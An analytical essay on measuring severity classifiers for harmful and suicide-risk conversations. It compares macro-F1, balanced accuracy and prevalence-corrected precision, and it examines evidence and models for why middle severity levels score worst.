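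*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real choice of this kind at Meta. Two automated judges marked 1,000 chatbot responses, 83 of which broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B had the higher macro-F1, 0.71 to 0.68, but Judge A had the higher balanced accuracy (another name for average recall), 0.81 to 0.75. If half the responses had been violations and the judges' error rates had stayed the same, Judge A would also have had the higher macro-F1, 0.81 to 0.74.

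Collot and colleagues say that Judge A is the right choice, and for their purpose they have a good argument. They want to compare how often different chatbots break a rule. If the true rate is x, a judge will measure

recall × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x)

so a true difference between two chatbots shrinks by a factor of recall minus the false alarm rate. That factor is 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B. A true gap of ten percentage points would therefore look like 6.1 points to one and 4.9 to the other. Even so, macro-F1 was not hopeless in their simulations. It picked the best of three judges 70.7% of the time, against 75.2% for balanced accuracy.

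A moderation team has a different problem, since someone must read every response the judge flags. Judge A's flags would mean reading 196 responses and Judge B's only 116, so a team with few reviewers might reasonably choose B. Average recall can't inform that choice because it doesn't measure the workload. It stays at 0.833 for Classifier A even when 95% of the responses in the medium queue don't belong there. That omission also makes average recall stable across test sets, which is useful for comparing classifiers.

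### Precision on an enriched test set

A test set enriched with harmful conversations makes precision look better than it will be in use. For example, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, tested SHIELD, a language model instructed to watch companion chatbots for behaviour such as encouraging emotional dependence. They used 498 synthetic exchanges, many with prompts written to provoke bad replies, and one author with clinical experience labelled the results. SHIELD caught 59.4% of the 64 concerning exchanges and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others, so its precision was 63.3%.

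Concerning exchanges made up 12.9% of that test set. For any other prevalence p, the expected precision is

recall × p / (recall × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p))

which is equivalent to a correction given in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018). At a prevalence of 1%, SHIELD's precision would be about 11%. At 0.1% it would be about 1%, or roughly 85 false alarms for every real one.

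Opitz describes a shortcut for estimating precision when there are several severity levels. The developer runs the classifier on unlabelled live conversations and records the share it assigns to each level. A level's precision is then estimated as its recall multiplied by its estimated prevalence, divided by that share. In the rarest of the three mixes, Classifier A would grade 13.1% of conversations as medium when 0.9% are, so its precision for that level would be 0.750 × 0.009 / 0.131, or 0.052. Old precision scores can't be used in the same way to estimate recall on new data.

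The same problem affects even a very accurate detector. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of them. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An automated judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its false alarm rate was under 1%, but its precision was only 54.5%.

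Stamatis and colleagues attribute this to a deliberately cautious threshold. The rarity of real cases seems a better explanation, since with the same error rates, precision would be 99% if half of the conversations involved risk, but about 11% on a general-purpose chatbot where one in a thousand did.

All of these projections assume that the conversations within each level resemble those in actual use, but research on hate speech gives reason to doubt this. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate speech detectors on three kinds of text and scored them by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The average score was 87.2% on short test cases written to probe known weaknesses, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on tweets drawn at random from a single day.

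Rarity is part of the reason. Only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, and *NaijaHate* (2024) reports an even wider gap for Nigerian Twitter, where 0.16% of tweets were hateful, compared with 31% in English hate speech datasets. Tonneau and colleagues also found that detectors confuse hate with merely offensive language, which was between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hate, depending on the language or country. About a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. If an academic dataset contains too few of these offensive posts, correcting for the prevalence of hate won't reproduce the false alarms they cause.

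The error can also go the other way. Krishnan and colleagues took all their posts from a crisis forum, so even their lowest severity level consists of posts that mention suicide. A false alarm rate measured on those posts would probably be too high for people asking a chatbot about recipes. OpenAI's mental health tests use conversations chosen for being difficult, and the company says the error rates don't represent average traffic.

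### Recovering an estimate for real use

Testing only on random samples would avoid the distortion, but it requires a lot of labeling. Tonneau and colleagues had three people label each of 240,000 tweets, 20,000 for each language or country. In Kenya, where 0.2% of tweets were hateful, this yielded only about 40 hateful tweets. Stamatis and colleagues found six cases in 600 clinician reviews. The judge detected all six, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 54% to 100%. Without enrichment, there are too few severe conversations to estimate accuracy well at the level that matters most.

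The solution is to enrich the test set with severe conversations and then correct for the enrichment when calculating the score. The evaluator records each conversation's chance of selection and weights the conversation by the inverse of that chance, so one with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 conversations.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) used this approach at Cisco to study how often language models disagree about harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. For each category, they took 200 conversations that an existing system had flagged and 1,000 that it had classified as safe, all from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They then reweighted the results by each category's share of production traffic, which was 0.88% for harassment.

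Flagged conversations were a sixth of the sample. If they make up 0.88% of the traffic, each unflagged conversation has to count about 22 times as much as a flagged one. A single disagreement in the unflagged group then adds about one per thousand to the final rate, and many of the rates in the study were below two per thousand.

Berlin and Swanda reweighted disagreement between models on yes/no labels, but the same weights work for a severity classifier. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations and a rough screening tool flags 2,000 of them. The service samples both groups, and annotators grade everything in the sample:

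| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in traffic | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Conversations sampled | 1,000 | 980 |
| Weight of each | 2 | 100 |
| Truly high | 60 | 1 |
| Truly high and graded high | 54 | 0 |
| Wrongly graded high | 20 | 5 |

When every sampled conversation counts once, the classifier finds 54 of 61 high-severity conversations, a recall of 0.885. Its precision is 54 / 79, or 0.684, and its F1 is 0.771. With the weights, there are 60 × 2 + 1 × 100 = 220 high-severity conversations, and the classifier finds 108 of them, so recall drops to 0.491. The false alarms now count as 20 × 2 + 5 × 100 = 540, so precision is 108 / 648, or 0.167, and F1 is 0.249.

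Recall fell here as well, even though it doesn't depend on prevalence. The screening tool flagged the obvious cases, which were also easy for the classifier, and left the one difficult case unflagged. Enrichment leaves recall unchanged only if it doesn't favour easy cases within a level. An evaluator who wants the macro-F1 for real use should therefore add up the weights in each cell of the confusion matrix and calculate all the scores from those totals.

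The weighted estimate is unstable, though, because one conversation accounts for 100 of the 220 high cases. If the sample had missed that conversation, recall would have been 0.900.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule, and select items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score from another model. For the same number of labels, this found 6 to 11.4 times as many violations as selecting by views alone.

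Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the unmodified score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unmodified score, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. By a standard formula, the 10,000 labels then gave only as much precision as about 100 equally weighted ones.

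Dobi and colleagues also add a small constant to every risk score so that no item has a zero chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for conversations that could never have been sampled. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes this problem in datasets built from filtered posts, where any hate speech that the filter misses is absent from the test. A classifier that misses the same posts would not score lower for it. Berlin and Swanda's 1,000 unflagged conversations guard against this, as does Stamatis and colleagues' random sample of 600.

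Mistakes in the reference labels also become more serious. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones as violations, about half of the recorded violations are false. In the example above, an annotator who mistakenly graded one harmless unflagged conversation as high would add 100 false high-severity conversations to the estimate. Rechecking the few unflagged conversations graded as serious would take little work.

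## Is the middle level really the one classifiers get wrong?

In the invented example, medium had the lowest F1 in every mix of conversations, but only because the example assumed that errors always fall in adjacent levels. Researchers make similar claims about real classifiers. Zhang and colleagues write that mid-severity risk is "substantially harder to identify than extreme cases", and Krishnan and colleagues say of earlier contests that "intermediate levels remain hard". Checking these claims requires scores for each level, which few studies publish, and a way to separate the effect of a level's position on the scale from the effect of its size, since a middle level may score badly because the data contain few examples of it.

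### Four levels of suicide risk

Krishnan and colleagues give the most detailed scores. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch over a week in May 2026, and their co-author Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist, graded every post on the scale from Indicator to Attempt. He had already written the definitions of the levels and the prompt for the language models, so a high score here means that a model's grades match those of the one clinician who wrote its instructions.

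As a check, Kim and two other psychiatrists independently graded a random 20 of the posts. Each pair disagreed on two or three posts, always by one level. That is good agreement, but only about one post in ten is Ideation, so a random 20 would contain about two. The check therefore provides almost no evidence about Ideation, the level that turned out to be hardest.

The study compared three kinds of grader. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns self-harm scores, which the researchers converted into four levels using cut-offs they chose by eye from the scores of these same posts. Nine general-purpose language models received Kim's definitions but no graded posts. The researchers also trained four simpler classifiers on the labelled posts and tested them by cross-validation. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the highest macro-F1, at 0.562. The larger Claude Fable 5 scored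 0.520 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.505.

The table shows F1 for each level. The "random guess" column is for a program that picks one of the four levels at random.

| Level | Posts | Random guess | Moderation service | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 127 | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.786 |
| Ideation | 54 | 0.148 | 0.175 | 0.319 |
| Behavior | 123 | 0.244 | 0.278 | 0.467 |
| Attempt | 212 | 0.311 | 0.712 | 0.676 |
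| Macro-F1 | 516 | 0.238 | 0.395 | 0.562 |

Two of these scores follow from the published ones by subtraction. Claude's Ideation score is 4 × 0.562 − 0.786 − 0.467 − 0.676 = 0.319. The moderation service's Behavior score follows in the same way, and the published weighted F1 scores confirm both.

For both graders, the two middle levels score lower than the two end levels. The moderation service is barely better than guessing at Ideation and Behavior. It put 21 of the 54 Ideation posts and 69 of the 123 Behavior posts in Attempt, so it graded at most 44% of the Behavior posts correctly. Krishnan and colleagues report that Ideation was the hardest level for every method they tried. The highest score any prompted model got on it was 0.324.

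The trained classifiers did even worse on Ideation. One of them weighs the words in a post and classifies it with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It never predicted Ideation, even though each round of training included about 43 Ideation posts and the researchers weighted the levels to make up for their unequal sizes. Its F1 for Ideation was therefore zero, and the other three levels averaged 0.533, which gave it a macro-F1 of 0.400. Its accuracy of 0.568 was still the second highest in the study, behind Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.591. MentalBERT, a language model trained on mental health forums, had the highest macro-F1 of the four trained classifiers, at 0.487.

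### Size or position?

Ideation has both the lowest score and the fewest posts, so the table alone can't show whether the low score comes from its position in the middle of the scale or from its small size. A trained classifier has fewer examples of a small level to learn from, and any classifier's precision on a small level drops when it mistakenly assigns posts from larger levels to it. The prompted models weren't trained on these posts, so only the loss of precision applies to them.

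The random-guess column shows how large that loss is for a grader with no skill. Random guessing correctly labels a quarter of the posts at every level, but its F1 is 0.148 for Ideation and 0.248 for Indicator because the levels have different numbers of posts. Guessing therefore produces a gap of 0.10 between those two levels, compared with 0.467 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Indicator and Behavior make a better comparison because they are almost the same size, with 127 and 123 posts, so random guessing does equally well on both. Claude scores 0.786 on Indicator and 0.467 on Behavior, and the moderation service also does worse on Behavior. Since Indicator is at the bottom of the scale and Behavior is in the middle, position seems to matter as well as size.

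The comparison probably exaggerates how much easier Indicator, the bottom level, is to classify than Behavior. Indicator's only neighbour is Ideation, which has 54 posts that could be misclassified as Indicator, while Behavior's two neighbours have 266. Indicator also includes posts from people worried about a friend, which differ from other posts in subject as well as severity. If the bottom level were mild distress in the writer, it might not be so easy to classify.

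A high F1 at an end level can also be misleading. When Krishnan and colleagues told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the higher level whenever it was unsure, it still correctly labelled only 94 of the 212 Attempt posts, a recall of 0.44 for the people in most danger. If it had labelled no other posts as Attempt, its F1 for that level could still have been as high as 0.61, nearly twice the best Ideation score. It is fair to call Ideation the hardest level by F1, but missing people at the highest level may be the more urgent problem.

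A level's size and position may not be independent. The researchers favoured posts from levels with few examples, but still ended up with only 54 for Ideation. They say this is partly because its boundaries are hard to judge. If a level is hard to recognise, people looking for examples of it will find fewer, so its position could be part of the reason it is small.

The same study has a second test set in which both middle levels are twice the size of the top one. The researchers used 405 single sentences written by a clinician: 180 for Indicator, 90 each for Ideation and Behavior, and 45 for Attempt. If Ideation and Behavior had still scored lowest on this set, it would have been much harder to attribute that to their size. But the study gives only overall scores for these sentences, with a macro-F1 of 0.737 for GPT-5.5 and 0.671 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

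### The same level names with different sizes

The 2026 IEEE BigData Cup, a contest, used the same four level names for Reddit posts, but the number of posts at each level is quite different. Li, Li and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, worked with its 1,635 training posts by 153 users. Of these, 611 are Indicator, 519 Ideation, 391 Behavior and only 114 Attempt. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and tested it on posts by users it hadn't trained on.

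The final version of the system had a macro-F1 of 0.819. Its recall was 0.770 for Behavior, the middle level, and 0.740 for Attempt, the top level, so the top level did slightly worse. In an earlier version, recall was 0.732 for Behavior and 0.671 for Attempt. The difference isn't reliable, because the test posts seem to have included only 73 Attempt cases, and three more correct answers would have closed the gap in the final version.

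Li and colleagues don't report recall for Indicator or Ideation, but their average error limits how low it could be. Predictions were off by an average of 0.186 levels over 1,087 test posts, or about 202 levels in total. Behavior and Attempt account for at least 78 of those levels, which leaves at most 124 mistakes among the 757 posts in the two lower levels. Combined recall for Indicator and Ideation was therefore at least about 0.84. Ideation could still have the lower recall of the two, but the model must have identified some Ideation posts, unlike the classifier that never predicted that level.

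Having more examples may not fully explain why Ideation stopped being difficult, because the definitions also changed. According to *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026), another paper from the contest, Ideation requires an explicit suicidal expression without a plan, and Indicator means no explicit mention of suicide. Kim's Ideation level includes hopelessness and feeling like a burden. A post that said "everyone would be better off without me having to bother them" might be Ideation for Kim and Indicator in the contest. The contest separates these two levels by explicit wording, which is presumably easier for a classifier to find.

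### Severe found, moderate missed

Recall doesn't depend on how common a level is, so it separates the effect of a level's size from that of its position on the scale better than F1 does. Zhang and colleagues report recall for the severe and moderate levels of their synthetic dialogues. Of the 1,000 dialogues, 45 are severe, 144 moderate, 121 minor and 23 no risk. The other 667 have labels outside the scale, either "not related" or "unsure". The researchers held back 150 dialogues for testing.

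They tested six general-purpose models, all now old, with five graded examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned two much smaller language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 700 of the dialogues. The published percentages fit a test set with 8 severe and 23 moderate dialogues, which gives the following counts for the models whose results can be worked out exactly:

| Model | Severe found (of 8) | Moderate found (of 23) | Correct overall (of 150) |
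|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 8 | 13 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 8 | 11 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 7 | 9 | 45 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0 | 19 | 102 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0 | 21 | 102 |

Across all six prompted models, recall ranged from 75% to 100% for severe dialogues and from 21.7% to 56.5% for moderate ones. The fine-tuned models, by contrast, found 82.6% and 91.3% of the moderate dialogues but missed every severe one.

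Zhang and colleagues write that moderate cases were difficult for all models, with false negative rates between 0.435 and 0.783. That range covers only the prompted models. RoBERTa's false negative rate for moderate dialogues was 0.087, the lowest for that level in the study.

The prompted models' results are evidence that a level's position on the severity scale affects accuracy. Moderate dialogues outnumber severe ones by three to one in this dataset, so a shortage of moderate cases can't explain why these models missed them. The fine-tuned models' accuracy seems to have depended instead on how many examples each level had. They were trained on roughly 100 moderate dialogues and about 30 severe ones, and learned to recognise only the moderate ones.

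The prompted results support only cautious conclusions. There were eight severe dialogues, so a model that found all of them could still have a true recall as low as 63%. A model that tends to grade too high will also find most severe cases without being good at recognising them, and the study doesn't report precision for the two levels. GPT-4o-mini correctly graded 21 of the 31 severe or moderate dialogues, but only 21 of the other 119.

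GPT-4o-mini must have had lower recall on both minor and no risk than on moderate. Its average recall over the six labels was 0.343, so the six recalls add up to about 2.06. Severe accounts for 1.00 and moderate for 0.57, which leaves 0.49 for minor, no risk and the two labels outside the scale combined. The same calculation for GPT-4o leaves 0.39 for those four labels, against a recall of 0.48 for moderate. Both models had lower recall on moderate dialogues than on severe ones, but their recall on minor and no risk was lower still.

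The fine-tuned models probably did badly on minor dialogues too. RoBERTa's six recalls add up to 1.89, of which moderate contributes 0.91. If the test set had the same mix as the full dataset, about 85 of its dialogues were "not related", and RoBERTa could only have graded 102 dialogues correctly by recognising nearly all of those. The recalls for "not related" and moderate would then make up almost all of the 1.89, so recall on minor dialogues was probably close to zero, even though moderate, the other middle level, was RoBERTa's best risk level.

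The dialogues also have a second label for the type of concern, with categories that include Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. The prompted models found more than half of the Ideation dialogues and half of the Attempt dialogues, but none found more than 44.4% of the Behavior dialogues. Ideation was the hardest level on Kim's scale, but here it was the easiest of the three and the most common. Behavior was the hardest, even though it was more than four times as common as Attempt. If the three categories are read as steps on a scale, the Ideation result is consistent with models doing better on larger categories, while the Behavior result is consistent with their doing worse on the middle level.

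### When an end level does worst

Ji and colleagues' classifier of unsafe chatbot question-and-answer pairs, described earlier, is a clear counterexample. It did best on moderate harm, which was its middle level and by far the most common one, and worst on minor harm. A level with a neighbour on both sides can evidently be easy to classify if the classifier has trained on enough examples of it.

Another counterexample comes from medicine. In *Multimodal Ordinal Modeling of Alzheimer's Disease Severity*, Rauchmann, Laib and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans and patient data, with clinical ratings as the reference. This task is far from grading conversation, but they report F1 and recall for each of three severity levels. The full data included 3,001 cases with no impairment, 2,276 with very mild impairment and 699 with mild dementia, and the test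 set had 776 cases.

Each cell gives F1, followed by recall:

| Data given to the model | No impairment | Very mild | Mild dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, education and a risk gene | 0.752 / 0.803 | 0.563 / 0.578 | 0.104 / 0.061 |
| Brain scan | 0.725 / 0.794 | 0.444 / 0.379 | 0.487 / 0.539 |
| Both, levels treated as unordered | 0.774 / 0.775 | 0.580 / 0.492 | 0.455 / 0.667 |
| Both, levels treated as ordered | 0.766 / 0.802 | 0.557 / 0.517 | 0.477 / 0.500 |

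Three of the four models had their lowest F1 on the top level, which is also the smallest level. The fourth, which used only brain scans, did worst on the middle level.

Recall changes the answer for the model that combined both kinds of data and ignored the order of the levels. It found two thirds of the mild dementia cases and only about half of the very mild ones, so the middle level was the one it missed most. The top level still had the lower F1 because its precision was just 0.345, with nearly two false alarms for every correct grade. A reader who asks which level this model gets wrong will therefore get different answers from F1 and recall. (This row needs some caution, because its F1 scores average 0.603 while Rauchmann and colleagues elsewhere give 0.510 as the macro-F1 of their unordered model.)

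Mild dementia is the top level only because the researchers left out the moderate and severe stages, which had too few cases. On the full clinical scale it would be a middle level. Similarly, if a test set for harmful conversation had no severe cases, moderate would become the top level, and a classifier could only get moderate conversations wrong by rating them too low.

A classifier can also overuse a middle level. Lamichhane (2023), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT for NLP-based Mental Health Applications*, asked GPT-3.5 to sort posts by 500 Reddit users into five classes, from Supportive to Attempt, and compared its predictions with experts' labels. Most of its predictions were Ideation, the middle class and the most common one in the experts' labels. GPT-3.5 hadn't trained on these labels, so it couldn't have learned from them that Ideation was common. The prompt listed the classes without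 defining them, and "suicidal ideation" is a plausible name for almost any post in such a forum.

The average recall over the five classes was only 0.33. When a model puts most posts in one class, that class tends to have high recall and poor precision, while recall falls for the other classes. Here, the levels around the middle were probably the ones the model missed.

### What the shared tasks left behind

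The contests that Krishnan and colleagues cite as evidence don't settle whether intermediate levels are harder to classify. In the 2019 CLPsych task, the second-lowest level, low risk, was again the smallest. It contained 10% of the users, almost exactly Ideation's share of Krishnan and colleagues' posts. The best official entry had a macro-F1 of 0.481, and Zirikly and colleagues report 0.533 for an unofficial variant by the same team. A classifier could get either score while failing completely on low-risk users.

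Part of the same collection would make a better test. *Cheap Ways of Extracting Clinical Markers from Texts* (2024) describes 332 expert-labelled posts, of which 49% are at moderate risk, 28% at high and 23% at low. Because the middle level is by far the largest, a classifier doing worst on it would be strong evidence that being in the middle makes a level harder to classify, especially if the classifier hadn't trained on these posts.

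The earlier contests, in 2016 and 2017, asked teams to sort posts from ReachOut, a peer-support forum, by how urgently they needed attention. *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (2017) tested several neural networks on both years' data. Crisis posts, the most urgent level, made up 0.4% of the test data in 2016 and 11% in 2017. All the networks did substantially worse on the 2017 data, although their scores for separating harmless posts from the rest didn't fall in the same way.

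That pattern suggests that the networks had trouble telling the upper levels apart and that the first test contained too few crisis posts to show it. Crisis posts made up only 4% of the 2016 training data. The 2017 posts may have been harder in other ways, but this looks more like weakness at the top of the scale than in the middle.

More recent studies often leave out the per-level scores that would help answer this question. Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, tested five language models on 1,200 short Reddit posts that psychologists and trained assessors had graded from 0 to 6, a scale with five middle levels. Claude 3 Sonnet did best, with an accuracy of 0.733 and a weighted F1 of 0.751, and most models' mistakes were mostly between adjacent levels. Such mistakes can happen at every level, so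 this finding doesn't show which level was hardest.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, tested twelve models on the five-level scale that Lamichhane used. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest macro-F1, 0.569. Its F1 for distinguishing any suicide risk from none was 0.812, so most of the difficulty was in choosing the right level of risk. The six models built for mental health had macro-F1 scores from 0.217 to 0.345, and Xiong and colleagues say that such models tend to underestimate severity. The paper's results tables for this task don't break the scores down by level either.

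### Where the lowest scores fall

In studies that report scores for individual levels, the level with the fewest examples often has the lowest F1 or recall, whether it is in the middle or at an end. This is true of Ideation in Krishnan and colleagues' posts, Attempt in the IEEE contest, and mild dementia in three of the four medical models. The effect is strongest in classifiers trained on the data. RoBERTa, for example, missed every severe dialogue.

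A level's position also has an effect of its own, mainly in models that were prompted instead of trained. These models did much worse on Behavior than on the equally large Indicator level, and they missed more moderate dialogues than severe ones even though moderate dialogues were more common. It is fair to say that a middle level starts at a disadvantage, but many examples can outweigh it. A developer can't assume that the weak level is in the middle or, especially, that the classifier handles the top level well.

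| Study and grader | What it graded | Support, lowest level first | Lowest-scoring level | Where that level is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues, moderation service and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Forum posts | 127, 54, 123, 212 | Ideation (F1) | Middle, smallest |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | Synthetic dialogues | 23 moderate and 8 severe in the test set | No risk or minor (recall) | Bottom or lower middle |
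| Zhang and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa | Synthetic dialogues | As above | Severe (recall of zero), with minor probably close to it | Top |
| Li and colleagues, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B | Forum posts | 611, 519, 391, 114 in the full data | Attempt, of the two levels reported (recall) | Top, smallest |
| Ji and colleagues, trained classifier | Questions with chatbot answers | Moderate is nearly three quarters of unsafe pairs | Minor (F1) | Bottom |
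| Rauchmann and colleagues, four neural networks | Brain scans and patient data | 3,001, 2,276, 699 in the full data | Mild dementia in three, very mild in one (F1) | Top and smallest in three, middle in one |

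## Why would the middle level be hardest?

A classifier might do badly on a middle level for at least four reasons. The level has two boundaries where the classifier can go wrong, and it often lies next to a much larger level. Many classifiers also pick the single most probable level, and a narrow middle level may never be the most probable. People may also disagree about which texts belong in the middle level. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors, so the right measurements can help to tell them apart.

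### Two boundaries instead of one

In a simple model, severity is a continuous quantity that annotators have cut into three levels. Each level is one unit wide, and its conversations are spread evenly across it. A classifier estimates each conversation's severity and assigns the level that contains the estimate. The estimate can be off by up to half a unit in either direction, and every error in that range is equally likely.

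Take a conversation that lies a distance d below a boundary. The classifier grades it too high only if its estimate is more than d too high. For d below 0.5, the probability of this is 0.5 − d, which is one in two right at the boundary and zero half a unit away. Adding up over the whole level gives

∫₀^0.5 (0.5 − d) dd = 1/8

so one eighth of the level's conversations cross that boundary. These are the error rates of Classifier A, with a recall of 7/8 for low and high and 3/4 for medium, which loses conversations at both boundaries.

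Larger estimation errors lower accuracy at every level, but the middle level still loses twice as large a share of its conversations as an end level. If the estimate can be off by up to e, where e is at most 1, a level loses e/4 of its conversations across each of its boundaries, and the middle level has two. A narrower level loses a larger share. If medium were only half a unit wide and e were still 0.5, half of its conversations would end up in another level.

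The assumption of equal widths is hard to defend, because an ordered scale ranks the levels without specifying the distances between them. Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, object to measures that assume fixed intervals between levels for this reason. In the boundary model, a level's error rate depends on the share of its conversations that lie close enough to a boundary for the classifier to misplace them. On a general-purpose chatbot, the lowest level includes requests for recipes and computer code, few of which are near the boundary, so the model probably understates the gap in accuracy between the lowest and middle levels.

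It also assumes that the classifier is as likely to grade too low as too high. If its estimates are too high on average, the recalls become:

| Average error | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 too high | 0.719 | 0.688 | 0.969 |
| 0.5 too high | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

A classifier that grades too high scores very well at the top level but almost as badly at the bottom as in the middle. GPT-4o-mini's results on the synthetic dialogues only partly fit this pattern. It did better on severe dialogues than on moderate ones, but it did worst on the two levels below moderate. The boundary model can't produce that result if the levels are equally wide.

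The model also doesn't explain errors that skip a level, unless the estimate can be off by more than a whole level. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the wrong grade to 41% of Krishnan and colleagues' forum posts, and was at least two levels off on 11%. More than a quarter of its mistakes were therefore too large to come from a slightly blurred boundary between adjacent levels.

### Overflow from a crowded neighbour

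A classifier can also wrongly assign conversations from other levels to the middle one. Classifier A, for example, labeled 225 low conversations as medium, along with 120 that were actually medium.

With Classifier A's error rates and L, M and H as the numbers of low, medium and high conversations, precision is

medium: 6M / (6M + L + H)

high: 7H / (7H + M)

Precision for the medium level drops below one half when its two neighbouring levels together outnumber it by more than six to one, and in the example they outnumber it by 11.5 to one. The high level has only one neighbour, medium, which outnumbers it by four to one, so high scores better even though it is smaller than medium.

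Overflow affects any level next to the largest one, whether or not it is in the middle of the scale. On a four-level scale where most conversations are at the bottom, the second level receives most of the false alarms, so fewer reach the third. On Krishnan and colleagues' scale, the largest level was at the top, so the overflow went down into Behavior. Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to choose the higher level when unsure, graded 118 of the 212 Attempt posts too low. Only 48 of its 516 grades were off by more than one level, so at least 70 of those 118 posts went into Behavior. Even if Gemini had graded all 123 Behavior posts correctly, its precision for that level couldn't have been higher than 123/193, or 0.64.

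### When the middle is never the most probable level

Many classifiers calculate a probability for each level and pick the highest. This can eliminate a middle level completely, as an ordered probit model shows. In this standard statistical model, true severity equals an estimate m plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the label depends on the band in which the sum falls. Jackman, in *Models for Ordered Outcomes*, derives the probability of each level as a difference between two cumulative probabilities. If medium covers the band from a to b, then

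P(medium) = Φ((b − m)/σ) − Φ((a − m)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean.

Medium has its best chance when m is exactly in the centre of the band. If the band has width w, each boundary is then w/2 away, and the probabilities are

P(low) = P(high) = 1 − Φ(w/2σ)

P(medium) = 2Φ(w/2σ) − 1

When m is at the centre of the medium band, medium is the most probable level if 2Φ(w/2σ) − 1 is greater than 1 − Φ(w/2σ), which simplifies to Φ(w/2σ) > 2/3. Φ reaches 2/3 at about 0.43, so w must be greater than about 0.86σ. Moving m away from the centre lowers the probability of medium and raises that of the nearer end level. If the band is narrower than about 0.86σ, then, medium is not the most probable level for any conversation, and its recall is zero. This would happen even if the classifier's severity estimates were as good as the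 noise allows.

The effect fades quickly as the band gets wider. At a width of σ, medium is the most probable level only for estimates in the central 37% of its band, but at 2σ the figure is about 97%. On a four-level scale, a middle level can be slightly narrower and still be the most probable for some estimates, because it has a narrow neighbour on one side. If the two middle levels are equally wide, neither is ever the most probable when their width is below about 0.67σ.

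*Noncrossing Ordinal Classification* (Qiao, 2015) contrasts this rule with one that picks the median level, where the running total of the probabilities passes one half. If a conversation has a 0.40 probability of being low, 0.25 of being medium and 0.35 of being high, the most probable level is low. The median level is medium, because the running total is 0.40 at low and 0.65 at medium.

In Qiao's example, a classifier has to guess whether a voter in an American election lives in a red, blue or swing state. Swing states hold fewer people, and their voters resemble those on both sides, so a classifier that picks the most probable answer seldom predicts "swing". The middle level's small size and its position both make it less likely to be picked here. Picking the most probable level gives the fewest errors overall, but it treats an error of two levels as no worse than an error of one.

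### One probability from two estimates

Some classifiers handle an ordered scale by breaking it into yes/no questions. For three levels, one binary classifier estimates the probability that a conversation is above low, and another estimates the probability that it is above medium. Frank and Hall point out in *A Simple Approach to Ordinal Classification* that the probability of an end level then depends on one classifier, while the probability of a middle level depends on two.

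Rotenberg, Faria and Caffo (2026), in *Classifier Pooling for Modern Ordinal Classification*, describe a version that obtains the middle probability by subtraction:

P(medium) = P(above low) − P(above medium)

If the two estimates are 0.60 and 0.30, then low gets 0.40, medium 0.30 and high 0.30. If the first estimate is 0.05 too low and the second is 0.05 too high, low and high each gain 0.05, but medium loses 0.10 and drops to 0.20. When the two errors are independent and equally large on average, the typical error for medium is about 1.4 times that for low or high. Errors in the same direction partly cancel, so medium's error is smaller when both classifiers overestimate severity.

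The two classifiers' estimates can also contradict each other, because each classifier learns its boundary separately. If one gives "above low" a probability of 0.40 and the other gives "above medium" 0.50, medium would have an impossible probability of −0.10. Rotenberg and colleagues prevent this by adjusting one estimate to equal the other. Medium's probability is then zero, so the combined classifier can't predict medium for that conversation.

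Frank and Hall's own version multiplies the probability of "above low" by the probability of "not above medium". If the estimates are 0.60 for "above low" and 0.30 for "above medium", medium gets 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and is the most probable level. Subtraction gives medium only 0.30, so low is the most probable at 0.40. Multiplication never gives medium less than subtraction does, but the probabilities it gives the three levels may not add up to 1.

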